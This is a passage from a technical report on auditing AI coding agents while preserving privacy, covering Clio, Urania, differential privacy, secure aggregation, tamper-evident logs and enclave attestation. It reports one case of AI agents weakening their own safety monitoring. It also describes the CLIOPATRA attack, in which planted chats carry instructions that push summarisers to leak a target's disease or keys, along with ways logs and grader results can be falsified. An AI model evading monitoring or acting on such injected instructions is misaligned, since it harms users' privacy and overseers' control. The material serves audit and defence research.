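Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include information about a village of 100 people or a business with 15. They considered formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the output, but found them hard to apply to detailed text. They instead combined several imperfect barriers and measured how much private information got through. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final clusters contained private data.

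A client could run a similar system on its own traces and send out only the summaries. But the third step would make rare failures hard to see. If a new kind of failure occurred in only three sessions, a minimum cluster size of 25 would either remove it or merge it into a group of more ordinary sessions.

Summaries can also make a client look worse than it is. Anthropic warns researchers that Clio's descriptions tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a model is asked to name a problem in every conversation and can't answer "none", it will name one. An insurer that received only the summaries couldn't check them against the conversations, and might charge the payments company for failures that were trivial or never happened.

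### An attack with planted chats

Tamkin and colleagues' audit looked for leaks in ordinary use. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could cause a leak on purpose. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset, plus a synthetic medical chat as the target, and repeated this for 100 targets. The attacker knew the target user's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the data and read the resulting summaries. The goal was to find out which disease the target chat mentioned.

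The attacker wrote chats similar to the target's, so that Clio would put them in the same cluster. They also contained instructions that pushed Clio's models to include the target's details in the summary. The planted chats counted towards the minimum cluster size, so a cluster could meet the minimum without including enough other people to conceal the target.

The attack was most successful when Clio ran on Qwen models. The attacker, who could decline to guess, named a disease for 65 of the 100 targets and was right about 64 of them. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's prompts, the attacker named a disease for 17 targets, all correctly. Guesses based only on age, gender and symptom would have been right for about a quarter of those 17.

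Larger datasets offered more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio used Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even in the largest dataset, every disease the attacker named was correct. A 2% rate gives an attacker little chance of exposing one particular person, but a system that handles medical chats shouldn't expose anyone this way.

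Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's final privacy check separately. They gave it 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted the disease, and it rejected none. More than half received the best possible score. The checking model's explanations were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common details. But the combination of common details was enough for the attacker to recognise the target.

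In another test, closer to the work of coding agents, the attacker recovered invented access keys from 56 of 100 chats in which a user wanted to build an app and put it online. The users told the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to reach the summary.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the overall risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring measures including better filtering of sensitive content and restricted access to Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt these measures are enough without a formal guarantee. Urania, a similar system with differential privacy, made the attacker's answers less reliable but produced less useful summaries.

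### The August 2026 pilot

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access to Clio's results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only clusters and totals, which Anthropic also published. The pilot excluded business customers' data. Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, some because they described ways around Claude's safeguards.

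Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a private tool could be exposed this way, because many unrelated users would have to use it and business data was excluded. Neither reason would apply to summaries of the payments company's own sessions, where hundreds of employees may use the same internal tool.

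The specialists worked from published material. Anthropic considered an attacker who plants chats, but judged the attack far too difficult for the reward. The attacker wouldn't know the research question or sampling period in advance. The planted chats would also have to be randomly selected from a huge number of conversations, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack because it assumed too weak an adversary. A study participant, or an acquaintance, could know the study's design and plant matching chats, and they argue that Anthropic's report and audit didn't consider an adversary who could do both. Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert very large numbers of chats, and malicious groups reportedly do this already.

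The attack still looks hard to carry out in practice against Anthropic's own studies, and nobody has shown it working on the live system. It looks much easier inside a company. An engineer who reads the payments company's weekly summary knows what it covers and when, and needs to influence only a few thousand sessions. If the monitoring covers every session, the planted ones don't have to be randomly selected to be included. The main deterrent is that the company's records would show who ran them.

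### Summaries that quote examples

If summaries quote the sessions they describe, private details can leak without any attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. A program grouped the conversations by topic and summarised each group by quoting examples. Planted strings were present in 52 groups, and the summaries of 50 of those groups repeated at least one. This high share is unsurprising because most conversations contained a planted string. The summaries repeated only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings, so the risk to any one string was under 3%, but each leak exposed a complete string.

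Mehta then published only groups with at least 25 conversations and ran a redaction program on the summaries. No planted strings remained, but this was an easy test because the redactor had patterns resembling them. Mehta tested the two measures only in combination. Redaction probably removed most of the strings, because all the groups that met the size limit contained planted strings, and an email address quoted in a summary is just as readable whether the group is large or small. A drawback of the size limit was that it reduced the number of published summaries from 54 to 32.

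Mehta recommends against quoting conversations at all, and notes that pattern-based redaction misses people a summary describes but doesn't name. For example, a summary of the payments company's sessions might mention that an agent printed the database password while fixing failed refunds. That sentence has no name, email address or password to redact, but anyone who knows which engineer fixed the refunds can tell whose session it was.

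## Limiting disclosure with thresholds, added noise and secure aggregation

A client that sends out totals has three main ways to limit what they reveal. It can leave out figures for small groups, add random noise to the figures it publishes, or combine its figures with other clients' before any outsider sees them. All three make the totals less useful to an auditor, usually by hiding rare failures first.

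### Minimum counts

With a minimum-count threshold, the client publishes a figure only if enough people or sessions contributed to it. If the payments company sets the minimum at ten engineers, for example, it removes any figure based on fewer than ten, then removes some of the others so that nobody can work out the missing ones by subtraction. Mehta points out that a minimum of 25 conversations doesn't guarantee 25 people. One engineer can easily run 25 sessions, so the company should count engineers rather than sessions.

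Thresholds are easy to explain, and the figures that are published stay exact. They prevent the most obvious exposures, such as a row for a team's only contractor. But the company applies the threshold to each figure separately, so a reader can still subtract one large total from another to work out a small one. To prevent that, the company would have to compare each new figure with everything it had already published, which soon becomes impractical if an auditor can filter a dashboard.

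The threshold can also reveal information. Suppose the company lists a type of failure only when at least ten sessions show it. An engineer who deliberately causes that failure nine times and then sees it listed can learn that someone else's agent failed in the same way. Requiring ten different people makes this harder, but not for someone who controls several accounts. Annamalai and colleagues note that OpenAI publishes usage results only for groups of at least 100 users, and that an attacker could reach that number with planted chats. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) consider minimum counts suitable only where everyone trusts the party running the collection, because that party could add fake contributions.

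For an auditor, the main drawback of thresholds is that they hide rare failures. In the earlier example of a failure that occurs once in 20,000 sessions, forty clients have about ten cases between them. Most clients have none and a few have one or two. If each client suppresses counts below ten, all forty report only "fewer than ten", which is compatible with any total from 0 to 360. Applying the threshold to the sum of the counts would preserve the ten cases, but someone would have to add up the clients' counts first.

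The worst failures are often the rarest. A client might have only one session in a year in which an agent deleted a live database, and any sensible minimum count would exclude it from a table. An auditor who accepts a threshold should therefore ask the client to report severe cases individually, with names and credentials removed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what the client publishes. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. The client computes its results with a program that adds random noise, so the same data can produce different reports. Call the program M, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible reports,

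Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

No report becomes much more likely because a particular record is in the data. The number ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which the likelihood can increase. The limit is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceeding the limit, and the simplest methods set it to zero.

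Suppose a reader knows whether the grader flagged each session except the contractor's, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it flagged that one. An exact total would reveal whether it did. A noisy total with ε = 1 can raise the reader's estimate to 23% at most. This limit holds whatever else the reader knows, which no threshold can guarantee. It also holds after any later processing, because nobody can remove the noise by analysing the published figure.

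The amount of noise depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it. Adding or removing one session changes a count of flagged sessions by at most one, so its sensitivity is 1. The most common method, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random number from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, gives the standard rule for the curve's width, or scale:

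scale = sensitivity / ε

The curve's height falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time the distance from the peak increases by one scale. A session that changes the true count by 1 shifts the whole curve by 1. With a scale of 1/ε, this shift changes the height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, the limit set by the definition. The noise's standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is about 1.4 times the scale.

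### How much noise an audit can bear

Suppose the payments company has 1,000 sessions, the grader flagged 50 of them, and the company publishes the count with ε = 1. If the company wants to protect one session, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 sessions, or 0.14 percentage points. This barely reduces the auditor's precision, because the sampling error at a 5% flag rate is already 0.69 points and the noise raises the total error only to 0.70.

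But the contractor may care more about everything the agent did for them in the past month than about one session. If one person can have up to 50 sessions, removing that person can change the count by up to 50. The noise then has a standard deviation of 71 sessions, or 7.1 percentage points, which is larger than the flag rate. The published count would be below zero about 18% of the time.

More figures also mean more noise in each one, because the ε values of overlapping figures add up. A breakdown by team uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count, since each session belongs to one team. But twenty breakdowns of the same sessions, by team, day, model and so on, have to share the budget, so each gets an ε of 0.05. Even if the company protects only single sessions, each figure then has noise of 28 sessions. That is 2.8 percentage points for a figure covering all 1,000 sessions,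 and 28 percentage points for a team with 100.

| What the noise protects | Figures sharing ε = 1 | Noise in sessions | Noise in points, for 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | One count | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| One session | Twenty overlapping breakdowns | 28 | 2.8 |
| One person, up to 5 sessions | One count | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| One person, up to 50 sessions | One count | 71 | 7.1 |

An auditor who knows only that a report has "ε = 1" therefore can't tell whether it is nearly exact or useless. The choice of protected unit (a session, a person or something larger) makes a fiftyfold difference here. It also affects whether protection weakens over time. If each weekly report has ε = 1, a session keeps that guarantee because it falls into only one report. An engineer who works all year is in 52 reports, so the engineer's guarantee weakens to ε = 52, which is practically no guarantee.

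The client can get more accurate figures from the same budget in several ways. It can limit how many sessions per person count. A limit of five reduces the noise to 0.71 points, about the same as the sampling error, but underrepresents heavy users, whose agents may fail in different ways. The client can also count the engineers with at least one flagged session. That number changes by at most one when a person leaves, so the noise is only 1.4 engineers. For many overlapping figures, Gaussian noise works better than Laplace noise if the client accepts a small δ. With δ at one in a million and ε just under 1, the standard formula in Razeghi's paper gives a reduction in noise from 28 sessions to about 24 on each of twenty figures, and from 141 to 53 on each of a hundred figures.

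Choosing the limit per person can itself leak information. Cheu and colleagues at Google set theirs automatically, at about the 83rd percentile of contributions. They show that if the system calculated that percentile exactly, an attacker could combine one person's encrypted data with 99 invented records so that this person's value became the 83rd percentile. The limit, or even the amount of noise based on it, would then reveal the value. Their system therefore adds noise to this calculation too, and uses separate records for it.

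The most effective remedy is more data. The noise stays the same size however many sessions there are, so with 100,000 sessions, protecting a person with up to 50 of them adds only 0.07 points of error. A large company can therefore use a level of protection that would make a small company's report too inaccurate to be useful.

The method is unsuitable for single incidents, however much data there is. Even with session-level protection, if the company uses a discrete version of the noise to produce whole numbers, a true count of zero comes out as one or more 27% of the time. A reader can't tell one leaked password from none, because the privacy guarantee depends on hiding that difference.

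The protected unit could also be an entire client. That makes sense when a vendor publishes an industry average and its customers don't want competitors to learn their rates. But the average then has to be nearly the same whether or not it includes the payments company's data, so the bank can learn almost nothing from it about the payments company. In an audit of one client, the noise should protect the people or sessions in that client's data, and the result should still name the client.

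The auditor also has to trust whoever generates the noise. If a client secretly ran the program ten times with person-level protection for 1,000 sessions, it would have a 73% chance of getting at least one result that understated the flag rate by 7.1 points or more, and it could publish that result. The next section covers how an auditor might check which program ran and how often.

### Secure aggregation

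Secure aggregation lets several clients publish a joint total without showing anyone their own figures. Each client disguises its figure by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the total.

Suppose clients A, B and C have 4, 7 and 2 confirmed failures. Each pair privately agrees on a random number: 22 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. In each pair, the client earlier in the alphabet adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it.

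| Client | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 22 + 8 | 34 |
| B | 7 | − 22 + 3 | −12 |
| C | 2 | − 8 − 3 | −9 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The auditor receives 34, −12 and −9, adds them and learns only that the total is 13. In practice, the masks come from a very large range and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a masked number looks completely random.

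The scheme breaks if a client disappears midway. If C loses its connection after agreeing its masks, the auditor has 34 and −12, which add up to 22 because the 8 and the 3 no longer cancel. A and B can reveal the 8 and the 3, which gives the auditor the correct total for A and B, 11. But if C's message was only late, the auditor can now unmask it and learn that C had 2 failures. Practical protocols deal with this by giving each client an additional private mask and distributing pieces of it among the other clients. For each client, the others then reveal either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

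This protocol takes several rounds of messages, and Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, report that its use at Google has been limited because phones must stay online throughout. They describe a new protocol in which each phone sends one encrypted message. The server can add the messages without decrypting them, and small committees of phones hold the pieces needed to decrypt the noisy total. Dropouts would be less of a problem for forty companies with servers that run all day.

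False figures are harder to deal with. If B reports 0 instead of 7, the total becomes 6, and the auditor can't see that B's figure is false because the mask hides it. Some protocols make each participant prove that its number is within an allowed range without revealing the number. This stops B from ruining the total by sending a million, but not from sending 0, which is a plausible number of failures. Secure aggregation therefore suits clients that want to know the true total, but it doesn't help an auditor deal with clients that don't.

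The exact sum can still reveal individual counts. If it is 0, everyone's count is 0. Any two of the three clients can share their counts and subtract them from the sum to get the third's. An auditor who secretly controls two of the participants can do the same, and Cheu and colleagues cite such fake participants as a known weakness of these protocols. Running the protocol again without B reveals B's count if the other counts have not changed.

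The usual remedy is to combine the masks with differential privacy. Each participant adds a little noise, so that the total contains about as much noise as a single trusted party would have added to it. Without the masks, each contribution would need enough noise to protect it alone. If the payments company's 1,000 sessions each carried their own Laplace noise at ε = 1, the combined error would be about 45 sessions, or 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.14 percentage points for noise added once to the total.

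With secure aggregation, the auditor can't tell which client each failure came from. An insurer that charges a whole group of companies the same premium may need only their combined rate, and a regulator may want to know whether a new kind of failure exists anywhere. But a bank that wants to know about the payments company learns very little from a total that includes 39 others. Secure aggregation does solve the threshold problem described above, because the forty clients can apply the minimum to their sum.

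### Urania

Free text is much harder to protect this way than counts, because there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. *Clio*, the Anthropic system described in the previous section, relies on instructions to language models instead. Google's Urania produces similar summaries with a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
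2. A clustering program with built-in noise chooses the centre of each group, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The system adds noise to each group's size and drops groups that then fall below a minimum.
4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords, adds noise, and retains the most common.
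5. A language model writes a title and description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

The system's privacy doesn't depend on a model following instructions. The writing model receives only noisy results, so it can't reveal more than they do, even if a planted chat contains instructions to do so. A malicious instruction in a conversation can at most change that conversation's position and its five keywords.

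The fixed list of keywords could itself contain a customer's name if it were drawn from the conversations. Liu and colleagues tried building the list from public chats, and also tried selecting words from the private ones with a noisy threshold. By their formula, if each conversation contributed one word, with ε = 1 and δ at one in 100,000, a word that appeared in 12 conversations would get onto the list about 73% of the time, and a word that appeared in three would get on less than once in 10,000 attempts. The threshold would also exclude words describing an unfamiliar type of failure if they appeared in only a few conversations.

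To measure how added noise affects the results, Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. With no noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. It covered 72% at the weakest privacy setting and only 8% at the strongest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. These declines came largely from the clustering program, which placed many cluster centres far from any conversations when more noise was added.

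Even the strongest setting was not very strict. Its budgets for clustering, sizes, keywords and the keyword list add up to an ε of about 5, compared with 17 for the weakest. With an ε of 5, one conversation can still make a given report almost 150 times as likely.

Language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, suggest that relying on common keywords makes the summaries more focused. But in one example from the original paper, where a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Both systems' summaries were poor, averaging less than 1.4 out of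 5 when the judges scored them separately. An auditor would learn little if a leaked password were filed under "software development".

The evidence that Urania leaks less in practice is mixed. Liu and colleagues tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was among 100. Their test scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance. Because the test barely worked on either system, it is weak evidence of how well Urania would resist a determined attacker. Annamalai and colleagues ran their much stronger attack, with planted chats, on a version of Urania whose keywords were the possible diseases. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary, so the attacker could not rely on what it found. At ε = 50, the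 share of right answers rose to between 58% and 100%. Both settings are far too loose for the formal guarantee to mean much, and Annamalai and colleagues chose them mainly for comparison.

Urania protects individual conversations rather than users, so someone with hundreds of similar conversations gets much weaker protection. It also forms new groups each time it runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a problem has grown since last month. Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, avoids both problems by measuring a fixed list of topics and limiting each person's total contribution. A language model writes the report from the noisy totals, and a checking program rejects any claim that the totals don't support. But DP-SPIN can't discover topics that aren't on the list, and when Razeghi planted a few records on a listed topic, the topic seldom appeared in the report. In a small comparison, a language model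 rated summaries based on plain noisy counts of existing categories about as highly as DP-SPIN's. A client that already scores its sessions on set dimensions could probably publish noisy counts without having a language model write a report.

### Systems in use

Google has used Urania on its own products. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Gemini to create or edit images, without anyone looking at an individual prompt or image. The paper reports about 800 groups of at least 50 conversations each, and the share of conversations in each group with features such as a request to change the background.

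The total ε was at most 0.04, with one conversation as the protected unit. For a single count, that would normally mean noise of about 35 conversations, which is negligible among 2.1 million but would add 3.5 percentage points to the error for a company with 1,000 sessions. Random sampling also strengthened the guarantee, because any given conversation was probably not in the sample. Even with 2.1 million conversations, the noise prevented precise comparisons of some finer details, such as how many adjectives people used for different purposes.

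The guarantee covers only what Google publishes. The company still holds the conversations, and differential privacy doesn't stop it from reading them. Another Google system addresses this by processing data inside enclaves, which the next section explains. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, a transcription app for Google's Pixel phones. If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them. Only approved programs running in an enclave can decrypt them. There, a small Gemma model sorts each transcript into a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting, and Google receives noisy counts of the topics.

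Developers can change the question they put to the model without a new privacy review, because the noise protects the answer to any question. The service that holds the decryption keys also records how often each upload has contributed to a result, so an analyst can't remove the noise by repeating the query and averaging the results. Deleting that record would also destroy the keys.

The two accounts of the system differ on what it protects. Lagzdin and Ramage report protection for each user at ε = 1, while the technical paper by Cheu and colleagues defines the protected unit as a single upload from a device. The two are equivalent only if each user sends one upload in the period covered. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that developers who want to protect a user for a whole week have to schedule uploads accordingly, and they plan to let the server regroup uploads by user.

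Lagzdin and Ramage also propose using a model in the enclave to grade Recorder's summaries. An auditor of coding agents would want something similar. The payments company could send its traces to an enclave, have an agreed grader score them, and let the auditor see only a failure rate with added noise. Neither the auditor nor the enclave's operator would see the database password, but nobody could read a flagged session to check the grader. The grader's error rates would have to be measured another way, such as on labelled test sessions.

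Google's newest design adds secure aggregation, in case someone finds a way to read an enclave's memory. Under the protocol that Gascón and Raykova describe, the server never decrypts an individual contribution, even inside the enclave. Google plans to use it to measure threat detection by Android's SafetyCore, which supports on-device protection against unwanted content. Secure aggregation only adds up numbers, so each phone has to do its own classification first, whereas in Recorder a model in the enclave can process a whole transcript. For agent traces, secure aggregation would mean running the grader on the client's machines, where the auditor can't see whether it ran as agreed.

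## Checking results computed on the client's machines

When a client runs the grader itself, the auditor receives a figure without seeing how the client produced it. Suppose the payments company reports that its grader flagged 1.5% of 20,000 sessions. The figure could be wrong in several ways, most of which can be accidental or deliberate.

Some sessions may be missing because laptops failed to upload them or because a manager left out a troublesome team. The company may have tested a different model or configuration from the one its engineers use every day. Someone may have changed the grader's prompt halfway through the year or edited the logs after an incident. AI agents can interfere too. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out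 tasks.

If the evaluation is a fixed test, the model may have seen the questions in advance. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, which found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. It also cites *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which describes a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the one with the top score. The client could also swap models after the test. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a company running a model for others could quietly serve a smaller or more compressed one than it advertises.

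### Signed and chained logs

The cheapest protection is a log whose old entries nobody can change unnoticed. The client signs each entry with a secret key, so that others can confirm where it came from, and links the entries in a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash, and that hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the rule for a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make and records each decision:

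h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the payments company edits entry 57, the hash of that entry and every hash after it will change.

Anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, though, and the result will look consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar log, therefore lets the operator copy the newest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The payments company could send its newest hash to the auditor every evening. It could still alter the day's entries before sending the hash, but if it changed them afterwards, the log would no longer match the auditor's copy. The auditor can't learn anything about the sessions from the hash. In *aiAuthZ*'s design, the chain covers short digests of the content instead of the content itself, so a client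 can later erase a customer's data without breaking the chain.

A hash chain reveals later edits but not events that nobody logged. A chain that has lost its newest entries also passes the check, because the remaining links are intact. Shaw demonstrated this with a system that saves each decision before it answers the agent. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, and found a record for every answered request. To confirm that the test could detect a loss, Shaw then weakened the system so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Across five runs with a database crash, the log lost seven decisions that the requesting software had already received. Every chain still passed the check, and only a comparison with the requesting software's own records exposed the loss.

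Saving first slows the server. On the laptop that Shaw used, saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one client organisation could make about 58 decisions a second. An auditor also can't assume that every approved action in such a log took place, because in Shaw's tests 4,548 decisions reached the requesting software after its two-second deadline.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as an explicit non-goal, and its guarantee covers only events that reach the recorder. When a client advertises a tamper-evident log, an auditor should ask how events get into it.

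### Records the client does not control

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case. A firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and contains three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The auditor needs another record to find out which, but would not have known to look without the gateway's records.

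Zhao also proves that signing cannot fix this. An agent that sent only the logged emails, all with approval, can leave the same log as one that also sent an unapproved email that nobody logged. An auditor who reads only the agent's log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can never safely conclude that every email had approval. Disproving that claim takes only one genuine email with no match in a complete list of approvals. A client's own log is therefore much better evidence that failures occurred than that none did.

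Most agents have no second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the software that runs the agent, writes the record. Readers of these records could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. The researchers then kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and comparing the two records in both directions revealed what the harness had left out and what it had added. Zhao reports that in one such comparison, a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and inventions, while a log kept outside the harness detected all of them.

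The payments company's auditor could check the session log against the model provider's bills for each request, the code-sharing site's log of pushes, and the bank's list of refunds. None of these outside records matches the session log exactly. For example, the provider counts requests rather than sessions, and a session that never pushes code doesn't appear on the code-sharing site. The auditor also has to decide how independent a record must be. Zhao treats a gateway run by the firm's IT team as independent of the team that runs the agent. That is reasonable for an internal review, but an external auditor may doubt the whole company and so need a record held by another organisation.

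The auditor should start from the outside list and look for each session in the client's log. Drawing the sample from the client's log can't reveal a gap, since every session in it is present by definition. If a share m of sessions is missing, the chance that n sessions drawn at random are all present is

(1 − m)^n

If 2% of sessions are missing and the auditor checks 150, the chance of finding no missing sessions is 4.8%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% are missing, the auditor needs to check about 600 sessions for the same chance.

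A 2% gap matters because it is 400 of the payments company's 20,000 sessions, more than the 300 that its grader flagged. If a company deleted only its ten worst sessions, a sample of 150 would expose the deletion only 7% of the time. If both records are digital and share an identifier, the auditor should match the complete lists. Sampling makes sense when someone has to compare the records by hand.

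Planted cases test the whole process at once. The auditor could arrange for an ordinary developer's account to run 20 sessions during the year in which the agent prints a fake password, then look for those sessions in the results. If the company were dropping a tenth of its failed sessions at random, there would be an 88% chance of at least one planted session being missing. A missing session is stronger evidence of a problem than a missing flag, because a complete log should contain all 20 sessions, whereas a grader that catches 93% of failures would be expected to miss one or two. The method depends on the company not recognising the planted sessions, so the passwords should look real and the developer's manager shouldn't know about the arrangement.

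### How enclaves and attestation work

Outside records and planted cases can expose many false results, but they don't show which program calculated the failure rate. For that, the client can run the grader in an enclave, which hides its contents from the machine's operator. Remote attestation then lets the auditor confirm from a distance what the enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the process, which for the payments company would go like this:

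1. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it, from the operating system up to the grader. These hashes are called measurements. Changing one line of the grader changes its measurement.
2. The chip puts the measurements in a report and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. The report also includes a random number chosen by the auditor, so the company can't reuse an old report, and a new encryption key that only this enclave can use.
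3. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the expected values. To know what those values should be, someone has to build the software from its source code and get exactly the same files.
4. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts its secret test material with the enclave's key and sends it. The company can check the report in the same way before releasing its traces.

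The report described so far identifies the program but not the result. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a hash of the input and output to the signed report, so that it identifies the result too. The system lets a developer prove that a public safety filter, or guardrail, ran on an agent's reply, without revealing how the agent works. In tests, verification detected all 10 attempts to modify the guardrail, all 100 attempts to alter a reply and all 100 attempts to alter the report. Running inside the enclave slowed the guardrails and the replies by 25% to 38%.

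The guardrail itself was much less reliable, as the content filter Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe material. A valid proof could therefore accompany many unsafe replies. A dishonest developer could also study the public filter and write an agent that gets around it. For these reasons, they warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which used to lie outside the protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how current hardware includes them. The main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, the link between them is encrypted, and the GPU releases its session keys only after its report passes the check. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used this kind of hardware to attest to evaluations, fine-tuning and chat sessions,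 and measured less than 11% overhead for common operations. Their system can also cover datasets too large for protected memory by hashing each record as the program reads it.

All of this depends on nobody extracting the chip's secrets. Chantasantitam and colleagues' analysis excludes physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips using software alone. Someone who obtains such a secret may be able to sign reports for software that never ran. The client has little reason to attack its own chip in self-monitoring, but in outside assurance it may have both a motive and physical access. An auditor therefore has good reason to prefer an enclave in a third party's data centre to one in the client's building.

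### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for testing a secret model with secret questions. The developer can first compress its model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the original model to the compressed version. The developer and the auditor then each send encrypted material to a new enclave, which runs the test and publishes one overall result, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Members of the public later use the model through another enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's. This protects users from a developer that passes the audit with one model and then serves another.

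The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. The model ran very slowly because these enclaves couldn't use a GPU.

| Set-up | Words or word fragments (tokens) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
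|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that ratio matches the cost of the processor without an enclave. At the prices they give, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU. The enclave alone roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. They expected a version with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but the overhead Chantasantitam and colleagues later measured suggests this estimate was too high.

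Compression also affected the results. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The two setups also had different context sizes. A signed link between two models proves that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike, so an auditor should test the version that customers will use.

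### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside organisations had tested a commercial Google model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Normally, either the evaluator has to reveal its questions or the developer has to reveal its model.

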